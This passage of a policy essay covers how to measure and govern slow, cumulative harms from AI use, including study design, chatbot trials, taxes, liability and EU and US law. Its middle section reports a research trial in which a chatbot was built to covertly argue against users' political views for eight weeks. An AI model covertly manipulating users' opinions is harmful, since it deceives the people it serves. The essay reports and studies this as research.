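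Testing all 600 doctors every year would be expensive, so the health service chooses 16 centres as sentinel sites, with 120 doctors between them. It picks large and small centres in cities and the countryside. It doesn't ask for volunteers, because the centres that came forward might be the ones already most careful about skills.

Finally, the health service decides in advance what result will trigger action. Assume that doctors' scores have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 8 points, and that earlier and later scores have a correlation of 0.8. With 60 doctors in each group, the estimated effect of AI then has a standard error of about 0.9 points. If the trigger is a loss of 2 points relative to the waiting centres, chance alone will set it off about 1% of the time, and a true loss of 3 points will set it off about 87% of the time. In response, doctors in centres with AI might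 read without it one day a week until their scores recover.

Officials who wait for the results before choosing the trigger may find reasons to tolerate whatever has happened. Canada did this in 1989, when it allowed nearly twice the cod catch that its usual rule implied. The *forever chemicals* essay recommends separating the estimate of a harm from the decision about what to do, a principle that a US National Academy of Sciences committee set out in 1983. In the example, statisticians would estimate the loss of skill, and the health service would state openly how much loss it would accept.

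### The number of people it takes

The 120 doctors are enough because the example looks for a fairly large loss. Many cumulative harms would be much smaller for each person. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each of two equal groups is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²,

where d is the true difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which statisticians call 80% power.

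| Difference (standard deviations) | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.2 | 392 |
| 0.1 | 1,568 |
| 0.05 | 6,272 |
| 0.02 | 39,200 |

Halving the difference a study must detect quadruples the number of people it needs. Detecting a loss of 0.05 standard deviations takes about 6,300 people per group, though such a loss would move an average person only from the 50th percentile to the 48th. A loss this small can still matter across a population. Suppose 2.3% of people start out with too little ability to do some everyday task without help. If everyone's ability falls by 0.05 standard deviations, the share rises to about 2.6%, which is some 28,000 more people in a population of ten million.

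Few deployers could detect this on their own. A firm with 500 employees, half of whom use AI, needs a difference of at least 0.25 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The firm would miss a loss of 0.05 standard deviations about nine times out of ten, so finding no loss would be very weak evidence that there is none.

The study needs more people if those in the same office tend to have similar scores. If whole offices of 50 people adopt AI together, and 2% of the variation in scores is between offices, the study needs about twice as many people, or roughly 250 offices in each group. Baseline scores reduce the number needed. If they have a correlation of 0.8 with later scores, the requirement falls from 6,300 people in each group to about 2,300. Deployers could also pool their results through a trade body or regulator, provided that they all used the same test.

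### Do the effects of repeated use add up?

A small effect matters more if it grows with each use. Several trials have followed chatbot users for weeks to find out whether this happens.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to type or talk to a chatbot for four weeks, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations with it. The updated results show no significant effect of these conditions on outcomes such as loneliness. People who used the chatbot more did worse, but they chose how much to use it, and lonely people may have talked to it more. Everyone used a chatbot, so the trial could not show what would have happened without one.

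*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 1,364 people to a chatbot that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks. Afterwards, users of the affirming chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one. They did not spend less time with other people. Their inclination to ask the chatbot for advice, relative to friends and family, rose early and the increase persisted. Their feeling that the chatbot understood them, however, grew from session to session, although the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations.

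This is good evidence that an affirming style changes how people feel about their relationships, at least for a few weeks. The researchers chose topics where uncritical agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship, so ordinary conversations may have weaker effects. The researchers leave open whether the effects would grow or level off over months.

The longest of these trials found the least accumulation. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. At the end, another group had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

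The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, that would have been a swing of about 1 percentage point, compared with 21. The 1-point figure on its own could easily be due to chance. Weekly surveys gave no clear sign that the covert effect was growing.

One reason is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It mentioned the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics. But the third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most chances had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, and their views shifted no more. A passing remark probably also persuades much less than a sustained argument.

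The effect also seems to have faded. It was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had given the chatbot an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had done so in the previous week. People were not randomly assigned to these groups, so the comparison is only suggestive. A side experiment offers better evidence. Users discussed social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably, which shifted their opinions by 0.168 standard deviations at first. Three weeks later 0.101 remained, a loss of about 16% a week. If every weekly conversation had the same initial effect and faded at that rate, the combined effect would level off at about six times that of one conversation. Harm can therefore build up even when each effect fades, but only if the exposures are frequent and later ones work as well as the first.

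The trial also shows the value of a baseline. A simple comparison of its two groups, 2,566 people in all, would have had a standard error of about 0.04 standard deviations. The actual standard error was 0.018, presumably because Velez and colleagues had already measured the same people's opinions. Without those measurements, they would have needed nearly five times as many participants for the same precision.

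Some effects grow over time. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make it act more or less eager to form a relationship. On a 100-point scale, the eager versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones at first, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth session. Users of all versions became sadder about parting from the chatbot, by about 2 points a week, and this sadness grew slightly faster with the eager versions. Much of the rise came in the last week, when users were about to lose access.

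Kirk and colleagues also ran a separate study in which 1,506 other people had just one conversation with a chatbot. A month of use made people about twice as likely to say goodbye to the chatbot at the end. After a month with an eager version, people were more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious, but this shift did not appear after one conversation. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so differences between the studies are weaker evidence than differences within each. A month with an eager chatbot did not detectably improve users' emotional or social health.

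The effects of repeated use therefore vary by outcome. Advice-seeking shifted early, political opinion hardly changed, enjoyment faded and attachment grew. Monitoring has to track the specific outcome that matters. A test of first impressions, for example, would have missed the growth in attachment.

These trials lasted eight weeks at most, and some studies are much shorter. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed 992 people for five days and found that chatbots with personal information about their users changed how people sought advice and shared information. A skill that wears away over ten years could look stable in any of these studies. The trials also recruited unconnected individuals. If someone's friends all take their troubles to a chatbot, that person may lose practice at listening without ever using one, and no trial of unconnected users would detect that loss.

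### Telling help from loss of control

Even a perfect record of AI use would not show who makes the important decisions. The warning signs RAND suggests, such as how often people override AI, can be just as ambiguous. For example, a careful official who reviews 1,000 AI recommendations, 20 of which are wrong, would override those 20. A careless official who overrides 20 at random would have the same 2% override rate but would probably catch none of the mistakes.

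A supervisor can tell a careful official from a careless one by planting errors. If the supervisor slips 50 wrong recommendations in among the real ones, the careful official should catch nearly all of them and the careless one about one. Airports already test screeners in a similar way, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. The supervisor has to remove the planted errors before anyone acts on them, and staff may become more alert if they know about the test. The test also covers only mistakes that the supervisor can recognise, so an official might catch every planted error and still never see the options that the AI left out.

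Li and colleagues suggest asking whether users understood the purpose of a recommendation, considered real alternatives and could refuse or revise it. Interviews could show this better than usage logs, though only for small numbers of people.

In 2025, Raymond Douglas, who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with Kulveit and colleagues, listed choosing indicators as an open research problem. He wanted a set of indicators that allows for important things that are hard to measure. He also warned that governments might have reasons to reduce human influence, and that an indicator can lose its value once people aim for it. For example, if a ministry rewarded offices for overriding AI more often, staff could reject trivial recommendations and approve the important ones as before.

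### Statistical warnings of a tipping point

All of this takes years of careful measurement. In 2009 the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues proposed a possible shortcut in *Nature*. As many systems approach a threshold, they recover more slowly from small disturbances. Researchers may be able to detect this slowing without knowing where the threshold lies.

In the simplest version, x is the distance of some quantity from its usual level, and

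x(t+1) = a·x(t) + a random shock,

where a is the share of a disturbance that remains after one period. As a rises towards 1, each reading looks more like the previous one, and the readings spread further from their usual level. If the shocks themselves have variance σ², the variance of x is σ²/(1 − a²). When a rises from 0.5 to 0.9, that variance roughly quadruples.

In 2011, Stephen Carpenter and colleagues reported a test of the idea on a lake in Michigan. They gradually added predatory fish and found warning signs more than a year before the lake's food web had finished changing.

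The method could work for queues. The checker in the earlier example needed ten weeks to clear a backlog of 200 papers when 80 new ones arrived each week, but would need 40 weeks if 95 arrived each week. If a preprint server recovered more slowly after each busy season, its operators would know it was nearing its limit, even while the average waiting time still looked tolerable.

The main difficulty is that detecting the signal takes a lot of data. If the true value of a is 0.5, five years of quarterly readings could plausibly give an estimate anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. Weekly readings narrow the range to about 0.4 to 0.6, but few people measure skills or public trust that often.

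Another problem is false alarms, since readings also spread out when the shocks get bigger, for example because AI companies release new models more often. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings pointed out in 2012 that looking back at past collapses can exaggerate how well the signals work. They simulated populations that were not approaching any threshold and picked out those that had collapsed by chance. These often showed the warning signs too.

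Some thresholds give no warning. The slowly filling stock in the second worked example clears by 5% a year at every level, so it recovers from a disturbance as fast at 99 units as at 20. The damage above 100 comes from the stock's effect on people, which its fluctuations would not reveal. Tipping-point signals are a useful extra check on a stock that someone already measures often, but they are a poor substitute for finding out what level does harm.

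### Asking experts

Where measurements are missing, governments can ask experts. In the largest recent attempt, Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025 (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading the others' reasons. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

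The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if nobody took extra precautions. Catastrophic harm meant, for instance, over a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues describe these figures as beliefs rather than calibrated frequencies. Specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues.

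The survey is probably least reliable for slow harms. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth when experts named their top three concerns, but 20th when they rated severity. Part of the gap may be because experts rated severity only in their own fields, while all of them chose their top concerns from the full list. The researchers also acknowledge that security disasters may be easier to match to the severity scale than gradual social changes. Few people would think of a billion people each losing just over $100 when they read the word "catastrophic", though the scale would count that loss as catastrophic.

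Expert opinion can therefore help a government decide where to put its first monitors, but experts cannot tell whether a harm has begun because they, like everyone else, lack the measurements to do so.

### Who holds the data

The companies that sell AI hold the most detailed records of its use. The *forever chemicals* essay cites the chemical company DuPont as a warning. Around 1961, DuPont's toxicologists found that low doses of PFAS, a family of long-lasting chemicals, seemed to enlarge rats' livers. The company suppressed the evidence, and public research took decades to catch up.

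AI companies have so far been more open than that about some matters. OpenAI staff co-wrote the trial by Fang and colleagues, and Anthropic publishes figures on how people use Claude. Velez and colleagues cite one such analysis, of 250,000 American conversations in late September 2026. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. These small shares help explain why there would seldom be an opportunity for covert persuasion. But the company chose the categories and the week, and the number of people involved cannot be calculated from the percentages alone. If Americans had 100 million conversations with a chatbot in a week, 0.01% would be 10,000 requests for a voting recommendation.

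Outsiders can check some things without a company's permission. Covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could check whether answers to the same prompts become more politicised. This would catch a change in the model but not a change in its users. An evaluator with full access to the model would have the same difficulty unless the company also shared records of how people use it over time. Li and colleagues call for researchers to have controlled access to such records. They also want companies to state which patterns of use, groups of people and periods their safety evidence covers.

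Long records of private conversations are also dangerous to keep, and software that searches them for signs of harm will make mistakes. Suppose one user in 1,000 is becoming dangerously dependent, and a detector catches 90% of those users but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Among a million users, it would flag 900 correctly and 9,990 wrongly. Li and colleagues warn that monitoring must not become an excuse for unlimited surveillance, and recommend collecting little data, keeping it briefly and asking for consent.

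A monitor of cumulative harm often needs only totals, which are easier to protect than individual records. In a survey method called randomised response, each person secretly flips a coin. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they flip again and answer yes or no according to the second flip. On average, half of all answers are truthful and a quarter are yes by chance. If 30% of answers are yes, the other 5 percentage points come from the truthful half, so the true rate is about 10%. Nobody can tell whether any one answer is truthful. The added randomness makes the estimate less precise, so in this case the survey needs about nine times as many people as a direct question, which already needs thousands to detect a small effect.

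Statistical offices have samples of that size, but their surveys were not designed for this purpose. The US Census Bureau has asked firms since 2023 whether they use AI, but a café that writes its menu with a chatbot and a bank that lets AI decide on loans could both answer yes. The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills comes closer to measuring a shared stock. It tested the reading, arithmetic and problem-solving of about 160,000 adults in 31 countries in 2022 and 2023, just as chatbots were becoming popular, so it provides a rare baseline. With about 5,000 people per country, it could at best detect a national change of about 0.06 standard deviations. But the previous round began about a decade earlier, and with such long gaps a decline could go undetected for years. A shorter test every year, with questions about how people use AI, would give earlier warning.

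## Rules for harms that no single deployer causes

In the first worked example, all 1,000 deployers could know exactly how much harm they were doing together and still adopt AI. Measuring a cumulative harm is therefore useful only if somebody can change what deployers do. Governments and professions can put a price on a use of AI, limit it, attach conditions to it, or make someone pay for the damage afterwards.

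### A tax equal to the harm

A corrective tax charges people for the cost their activity imposes on others. The economist Arthur Pigou proposed the idea in 1920, with factory smoke as one of his examples. In the worked example, each adoption costs the adopter 0.02 and everybody else 19.98. If the government charges 19.98 per adoption, the adopter faces the full cost of 20 and goes ahead only if AI is worth more than that. The government doesn't have to know in advance which uses are worth it, because deployers reveal this by paying or not paying.

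Suppose 300 of the deployers each value AI at 30 and the other 700 each value it at 10. For the totals below, suppose also that the government returns the revenue to the group.

| Tax per adoption | Who adopts | Total for the group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All 1,000 | −4,000 |
| 5 | All 1,000 | −4,000 |
| 19.98 | The 300 who gain most | +3,000 |
| 35 | Nobody | 0 |

With the right tax, the 300 adopters pay 5,994 in total. Sharing this equally among the 1,000 deployers gives each about 6, which almost exactly covers the harm each suffers from the 300 adoptions. A tax that is too high would also do harm, by preventing adoptions that would have left the group 3,000 better off. Here any tax between 9.98 and 29.98 would have the same effect as the ideal one, so the estimate of the harm could be wrong by half without changing the result. Real deployers' gains are less clearly separated into high and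 low, so a larger error would lead more of them to make the wrong choice.

### Finding something to tax

A tax needs a base, the thing the government counts and charges for. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, favour taxes on specific harms but describe several difficulties in choosing the base. AI is hard to define, and it can be unclear whether a firm that adapts another company's model is a developer. Firms can relabel a product or stay just below a size limit. A tax on tokens, the units of text that models process, would miss the training of new models and might push large firms to build their own systems. Electricity is easy to meter, and Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' power use. But a data centre's power use does not measure whether its customers are losing skills.

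The main problem with using a token tax to address cumulative harms is that the same amount of use can do very different amounts of damage. A tutoring program that asks a student ten questions may use ten times as many tokens as a chatbot that just gives the answer. The tax on the tutoring would then be ten times as high, even though that kind of help did no harm in the Turkish school experiment, while giving students the answers lowered their test scores. Similarly, the damage from a hiring model depends on how many other employers use it.

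Faivre and Cen suggest that a tax on unusually high profits could raise money from large AI companies even when nobody can trace a harm to any one deployment. The revenue could pay for monitoring or help the people affected, but the tax would not steer deployers away from more harmful uses. Companies might also pass the cost on to customers, move their computing abroad or lobby for exemptions, while the people who would benefit from the tax are scattered and less able to lobby. Some harms, such as discrimination, may be unsuitable for any tax, because putting a price on a harm implies that some amount of it is acceptable.

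Taxes have practical advantages. Firms already file returns that governments audit, and the US Senate can pass many tax measures with a simple majority.

### A tax that rises in calm years

Meng proposes a tax that covers the three harms to others in the model of cognitive debt. The tax increases as society relies more on AI. It also depends on the concentration of the AI market, measured as the sum of the squares of the companies' market shares. This sum is 0.2 for five equal companies and 1 for a single company.

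In one version of the model, the yearly chance of a crisis is 1 − e^(−λMΩ), where M is that index, Ω is the ratio of cognitive debt to skill, and λ sets the overall level of risk. If λ is 1 and the debt ratio is 0.5, the chance is about 10% with five equal companies and 39% with one. The index probably understates the risk in a market of several companies, because their models share errors. Five models with an error correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones under the formula for correlated judges.

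The tax would be highest after a long calm, when people rely most on AI and worry least. Meng compares it to rules that make banks build up reserves in good times. That makes sense in the model, but a government would have to raise the tax in years when nothing had gone wrong. It would also need to know the debt ratio, which nobody can observe directly. Meng suggests approximating it with the overall share of work done with AI, but that would again count a good tutor as a substitute for thinking.

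### Limits on volume

A limit needs a countable unit and an estimate of how many units the shared stock can bear, such as 5 a year in the example of the slowly filling stock.

The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 when a limit works better than a tax. With a tax, the government sets the price and has to guess how much activity will follow, while with a limit it sets the amount of activity and has to guess the cost. A limit is safer if harm rises steeply near a known threshold, because a wrong guess about the amount is then more dangerous. If harm rises evenly, a tax is usually better because it lets the most valuable uses continue.

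Limits suit shared resources such as reviewers' time, because each submission uses roughly the same amount. But a cap on each person, like arXiv's, does not cap the total. Most other uses of AI have no obvious unit to count. A hospital that reads 10,000 scans with AI could count as one deployment or as 10,000. A limit also requires a way to divide the permitted amount. If early users get their shares for free, as many fishers got their quotas, later users have to buy theirs.

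### Professional rules and required practice

Professions can draw finer distinctions than a tax or a limit, just as hospital specialists decide which infections need a reserve antibiotic. Radiologists could similarly agree to form their own opinion of a scan before looking at the AI's marks. This requires a profession with shared training and some power over its members, and most people who use AI at work don't belong to one. Even where one exists, members who follow its rules may lose business to cheaper competitors who can ignore them.

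A profession or regulator can also require practice without AI. Meng recommends professional exams without AI and drills in which an organisation has to cope with an AI failure. Meng also proposes a minimum ratio of skill to cognitive debt, modelled on banks' capital requirements, but leaves its effects for future work.

How much practice people need depends on how fast their skill fades. Suppose skill decays by 4% a year and full-time unaided work adds 4 units a year, which keeps skill at 100. If people give half of each day's work to AI, they gain only 2 units a year, and skill eventually falls to 50. Requiring one day in five without AI raises the gain to 2.4 units, but skill still falls to 60. If people instead spend that day on training that builds skill three times as fast as unaided work, they gain 4 units and skill stays at 100. A rule that sets only the number of hours could therefore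 cost a lot and achieve little.

Other rules require a person to take part in a decision. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. One difficulty is workload. An official who has to approve 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. An oversight rule may therefore preserve the official's job without ensuring that the official's judgement affects the decision. To do both, it would have to limit the caseload and test whether reviewers catch planted errors.

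### Liability when everyone contributed a little

Liability makes whoever caused a harm pay for it afterwards, so the government doesn't have to predict the harm. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare liability with other ways of governing new technology, drawing on work by the law scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens. Narayanan and Kapoor think liability suits AI better than trying to assess every risk in advance, but note that causes may be uncertain and that fear of lawsuits may discourage useful products.

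Cumulative harms make the first of these problems much worse. A claimant usually has to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's act. But each of the 1,000 deployers who added to the slowly filling stock could truthfully tell a court that the stock would have crossed the threshold in the same year without their contribution. Many claimants would also have lost too little to sue. If a million people each lose £20, the total loss is £20 million, but hardly anyone will hire a lawyer to recover £20.

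Courts have sometimes found ways around this. *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), decided by the Supreme Court of California, concerned DES, a drug that had caused cancer in the daughters of women who took it during pregnancy. Many companies had made DES, and the daughters could not find out which company had made the pills their mothers took. The court allowed them to recover damages from each company in proportion to its share of the market. If the 1,000 deployers each paid for a thousandth of the total harm of 20,000, each would owe 20, almost the same as under the corrective tax. But AI deployments differ from one another in a way that the companies' versions of DES did not, and a court would still have to establish the total harm.

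Monoculture can make liability easier to pursue, because the shared vendor is an obvious defendant. In May 2025 a federal judge in California provisionally allowed older job applicants to join in a single age discrimination claim against Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applications. Such a case can address a pattern that no single employer's records would show. But claimants still need a law that recognises their injury. US law prohibits age discrimination in hiring, but there is no comparable right to a doctor who has kept up their skills or to a well-maintained encyclopaedia.

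The same gap exists in Europe. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive that would have made it easier to prove that an AI system had caused damage, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. New EU rules on defective products, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, cover software. They compensate people for injury, damaged property and lost data, but generally only when a product is defective. A chatbot isn't defective because it draws people away from a public forum by giving good answers.

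### Would farmers' districts work for AI?

*Lessons on Innovation from the USDA*, a 2026 essay from the Washington think tank Foundation for American Innovation, proposes the soil conservation districts as a model for AI. Nearly 3,000 districts still operate. The essay says they survived because farmers voted them into being and so regarded them as their own, and because federal experts helped any district that asked. For AI, it recommends a standards body that firms regard as their own, with staff who help firms meet the standards as well as check whether they have. It suggests the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office, for the role.

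This part of the proposal fits the districts' record well. Farmers accepted advice and money, and the districts rarely used their power to regulate. A small firm that wants to use AI responsibly may also lack the staff to work out how, and free help would reach it sooner than an inspector would.

Farmers, however, had more to gain from taking care than most AI deployers would. The small farmer in the earlier example kept half of the benefit of a fallow strip, whereas each of the 1,000 deployers bears only a thousandth of the harm it causes. Suppose a more careful system costs a deployer 1 extra and halves the harm from 20 to 10. The deployer's share of the 10 saved is only 0.01, so even excellent advice would not make the system worth buying. Government could pay the difference, as it does for farmers. Between 2009 and 2018, the main federal conservation programme for working farms committed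 more than $13.8 billion to over 384,000 farmers and ranchers, about $36,000 each. The proposal for AI includes technical help but no comparable payments.

Slow approval is another difficulty. The Foundation for American Innovation itself estimates that a farming method proven in 2026 would enter the full national list of approved practices around 2031. An AI standard that took five years to approve would apply to models that few people still used.

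A district for AI would also have to decide who votes. Both tenants and owners could vote on the farmers' districts, so many of the people whose crops might be buried by blowing sand had a say, but people hundreds of miles away who breathed the dust did not. With AI, more of those harmed may be outsiders, such as job applicants, patients, trainees or readers. In the first worked example, the deployers bear all the harm, so each has good reason to vote for a limit. If they bore only 5 of the 20 units of harm from each adoption, each would end up 5 units better off when all adopted and might well vote against a limit, while outsiders would lose 15,000 units in total.

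Outsiders could have their own seats. Britain's General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, has equal numbers of doctors and lay members on its governing body. That works where someone can appoint people to speak for patients in general. It is harder to choose representatives for future programmers who will look for an answer that nobody posted. A district run by deployers therefore seems best suited to harms that deployers do to one another, such as overloading reviewers they share.

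### What European law covers

The AI Act, one of two EU laws that use the term "systemic risk", defines it as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, could affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and could spread at scale. The law presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that come from its use, and report serious incidents.

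On paper, that could include slow harms to society, but the code of practice that many providers follow concentrates on four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Providers who sign it must also look for other systemic risks. The duty to report serious incidents helps less, because it covers events such as a death, a disrupted power grid or a breach of fundamental rights, and a gradual loss of skill might never produce one. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that even some sudden and dramatic events could go unreported unless regulators interpret the duty in light of its purpose.

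The Digital Services Act comes closer to regulating aggregate effects. It applies to online platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million. Designated services must assess every year the risks that their design and use pose to areas such as elections, public debate, children and mental health, and then reduce those risks. Outside auditors check their work, and approved researchers can request data. The assessment covers the combined effects of everyone's use of a service, so a company cannot dismiss a harm just because each conversation was harmless.

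But both laws generally require each company to assess its own model or service. Suppose five companies each add 2 units a year to the slowly filling stock, 5% of which clears each year. One company alone would never raise the stock above 40, so each of the five could honestly report no serious risk. Together they would push it towards 200, twice the threshold. Someone would have to add up the contributions to detect this, and neither law gives a provider the data to do so.

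### American law and the proposals for frontier labs

US federal policy gives little attention to slow harms. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to classify 684 enacted and proposed federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that cover it in detail |
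|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 82 | 24 |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 64 | 16 |
| Pollution of the information ecosystem | 41 | 12 |
| Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | 16 | 0 |
| Risks from interacting AI agents | 9 | 1 |

The gaps tend to occur where harms are complex, indirect or cumulative, or where nobody is clearly responsible. The count leaves out general laws on competition, discrimination and consumer protection, which also apply to companies that use AI. It is therefore good evidence of what federal AI policy has concentrated on, but weaker evidence that people are unprotected.

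State laws on the most powerful models in California, New York and Illinois similarly focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would set national rules on audits, incident reports and catastrophic risk, mainly for the largest developers. Federal legislation has largely stalled, but Stanton (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027.

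In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, recommends legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in AI companies, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier of AI development. He opposes a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

The five principles all concern how companies build and release frontier models, and none is aimed at harms that add up across deployers. A company could satisfy all five while thousands of employers used the same model to reject the same applicants. Two of the principles might help indirectly. A slower pace would give schools and professions more time to adapt, and embedded evaluators might see records of use that outsiders cannot, if their remit allowed it. The proposed speed limit includes a wait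 of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. That is only slightly longer than the eight-week persuasion trial, and much too short to detect a skill fading over years.

Other proposals from Anthropic come closer to addressing cumulative harm. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) describes a separate economic plan that includes wage insurance, capital accounts and a larger safety net. These would compensate people for lost work but would not restore the influence workers lose when employers no longer need them. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says federal law should override state law only on the safety matters it covers and leave others, such as consumer protection, to the states. States could then develop rules for deployers even if Congress regulated only the frontier labs.

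### Too early to know, too late to change

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that applies to all of these rules. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, industries, habits and jobs depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Cumulative harms make the dilemma worse because evidence of them takes longer to appear.

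Lawmaking adds further delay. Hung and colleagues found that some of the federal measures they studied took more than a year to pass, including one that took 664 days. By comparison, GPT-5.1 came out fewer than 100 days after GPT-5. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI policy, notes that putting off action also has risks, even though governments are tempted to do so when they are uncertain.

Agreeing on a trigger in advance is one way to avoid choosing between acting too early and acting too late. In the example of the slowly filling stock with a threshold of 100, suppose nobody knows whether 5% or 20% clears each year, and the only remedy is to halve the inflow of 10 units.

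| When deployers halve the inflow | If 5% clears each year | If 20% clears each year |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Stock stays below 100 | Stock stays below 25, and the sacrifice was unnecessary |
| When the stock passes 60 | Seven years of full use, then the stock stays below 100 | Stock never passes 50, so full use continues |
| When people notice the damage, in year 19 | Stock never falls below 100 again | There is no damage to notice |

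The trigger works as well as early action if the harm is real and imposes no burden if it is not. It also leaves room for delay, because halving the inflow in year 13 would still be enough. These advantages depend on someone measuring the stock every year and knowing roughly where the threshold is.

Policy proposals tend not to fully specify how harms would be measured, what threshold would trigger a rule, or which institutions would do the assessing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI's proposed framework for regulating frontier models covers these in much less detail than the overriding of state laws. If a rule has no numerical threshold, people will have to argue over when it applies later, when more of them have something to lose.

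Even a precise trigger can fail if officials are free to ignore it, as Canada's were with cod. A law can make the trigger harder to ignore by having permission for a use lapse on a set date unless those who want to continue show that the measurements are still acceptable. If the measurements are poor, though, useful deployments may end for lack of evidence.

Staged rollout means introducing AI in some places before others. This preserves a comparison group and people who can still do the work unaided and teach it to others. It works best when one organisation, such as a health service, controls the timing, and poorly when a company releases a chatbot worldwide on one day.

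Reversibility means keeping the ability to stop relying on an AI system, for example by retaining some trained staff or writing contracts that let a public office leave its supplier. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and policies that are easy to correct. LawAI makes a similar argument for keeping options open in AI policy, but assumes a real possibility that AI will transform society within ten years. The case for reversibility in cumulative harms doesn't depend on that assumption, since a hospital may want its doctors to regain lost skills even if AI progress slows.

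Reliance on AI may become hard to reverse sooner than people expect. Meng describes a "false-correction loop" in which an AI failure leads people to use more AI. If their skills have declined but they still have to meet the same output target, it can make sense for each of them to fix the AI's mistakes with more AI instead of relearning the work. This is a prediction from a model, but it suggests that a government shouldn't count on a crisis to make people cut back on their own. It might have to lower targets for a while to give them time to practise.

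### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and keep working. They argue mainly against restricting powerful AI to a few hands. They expect such restrictions to fail because the necessary knowledge is already widespread, and to concentrate power if they succeed. They recommend protecting the free press and labour markets, funding research on risks, setting up early warning systems and spreading regulation over several bodies. Many of these steps would help whether AI proves to be an ordinary technology or a far more dangerous one.

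They also take slow, society-wide harms seriously. They think that if AI develops like earlier technologies, risks such as growing inequality and loss of trust are far more important than a machine takeover, though these risks are unlikely to threaten human existence.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, describes three features that make a government measure harder to justify: it restricts people before there is evidence of harm, it burdens people who are not directly responsible, or it bypasses normal lawmaking. If a legislature taxed or limited deployers after monitoring had found a harm, the measure would have none of these features. The essay is therefore a stronger objection to early bans than to most of the rules for cumulative harm. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review one another's work,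 similarly notes that the earlier essay's argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as misinformation or the displacement of workers.

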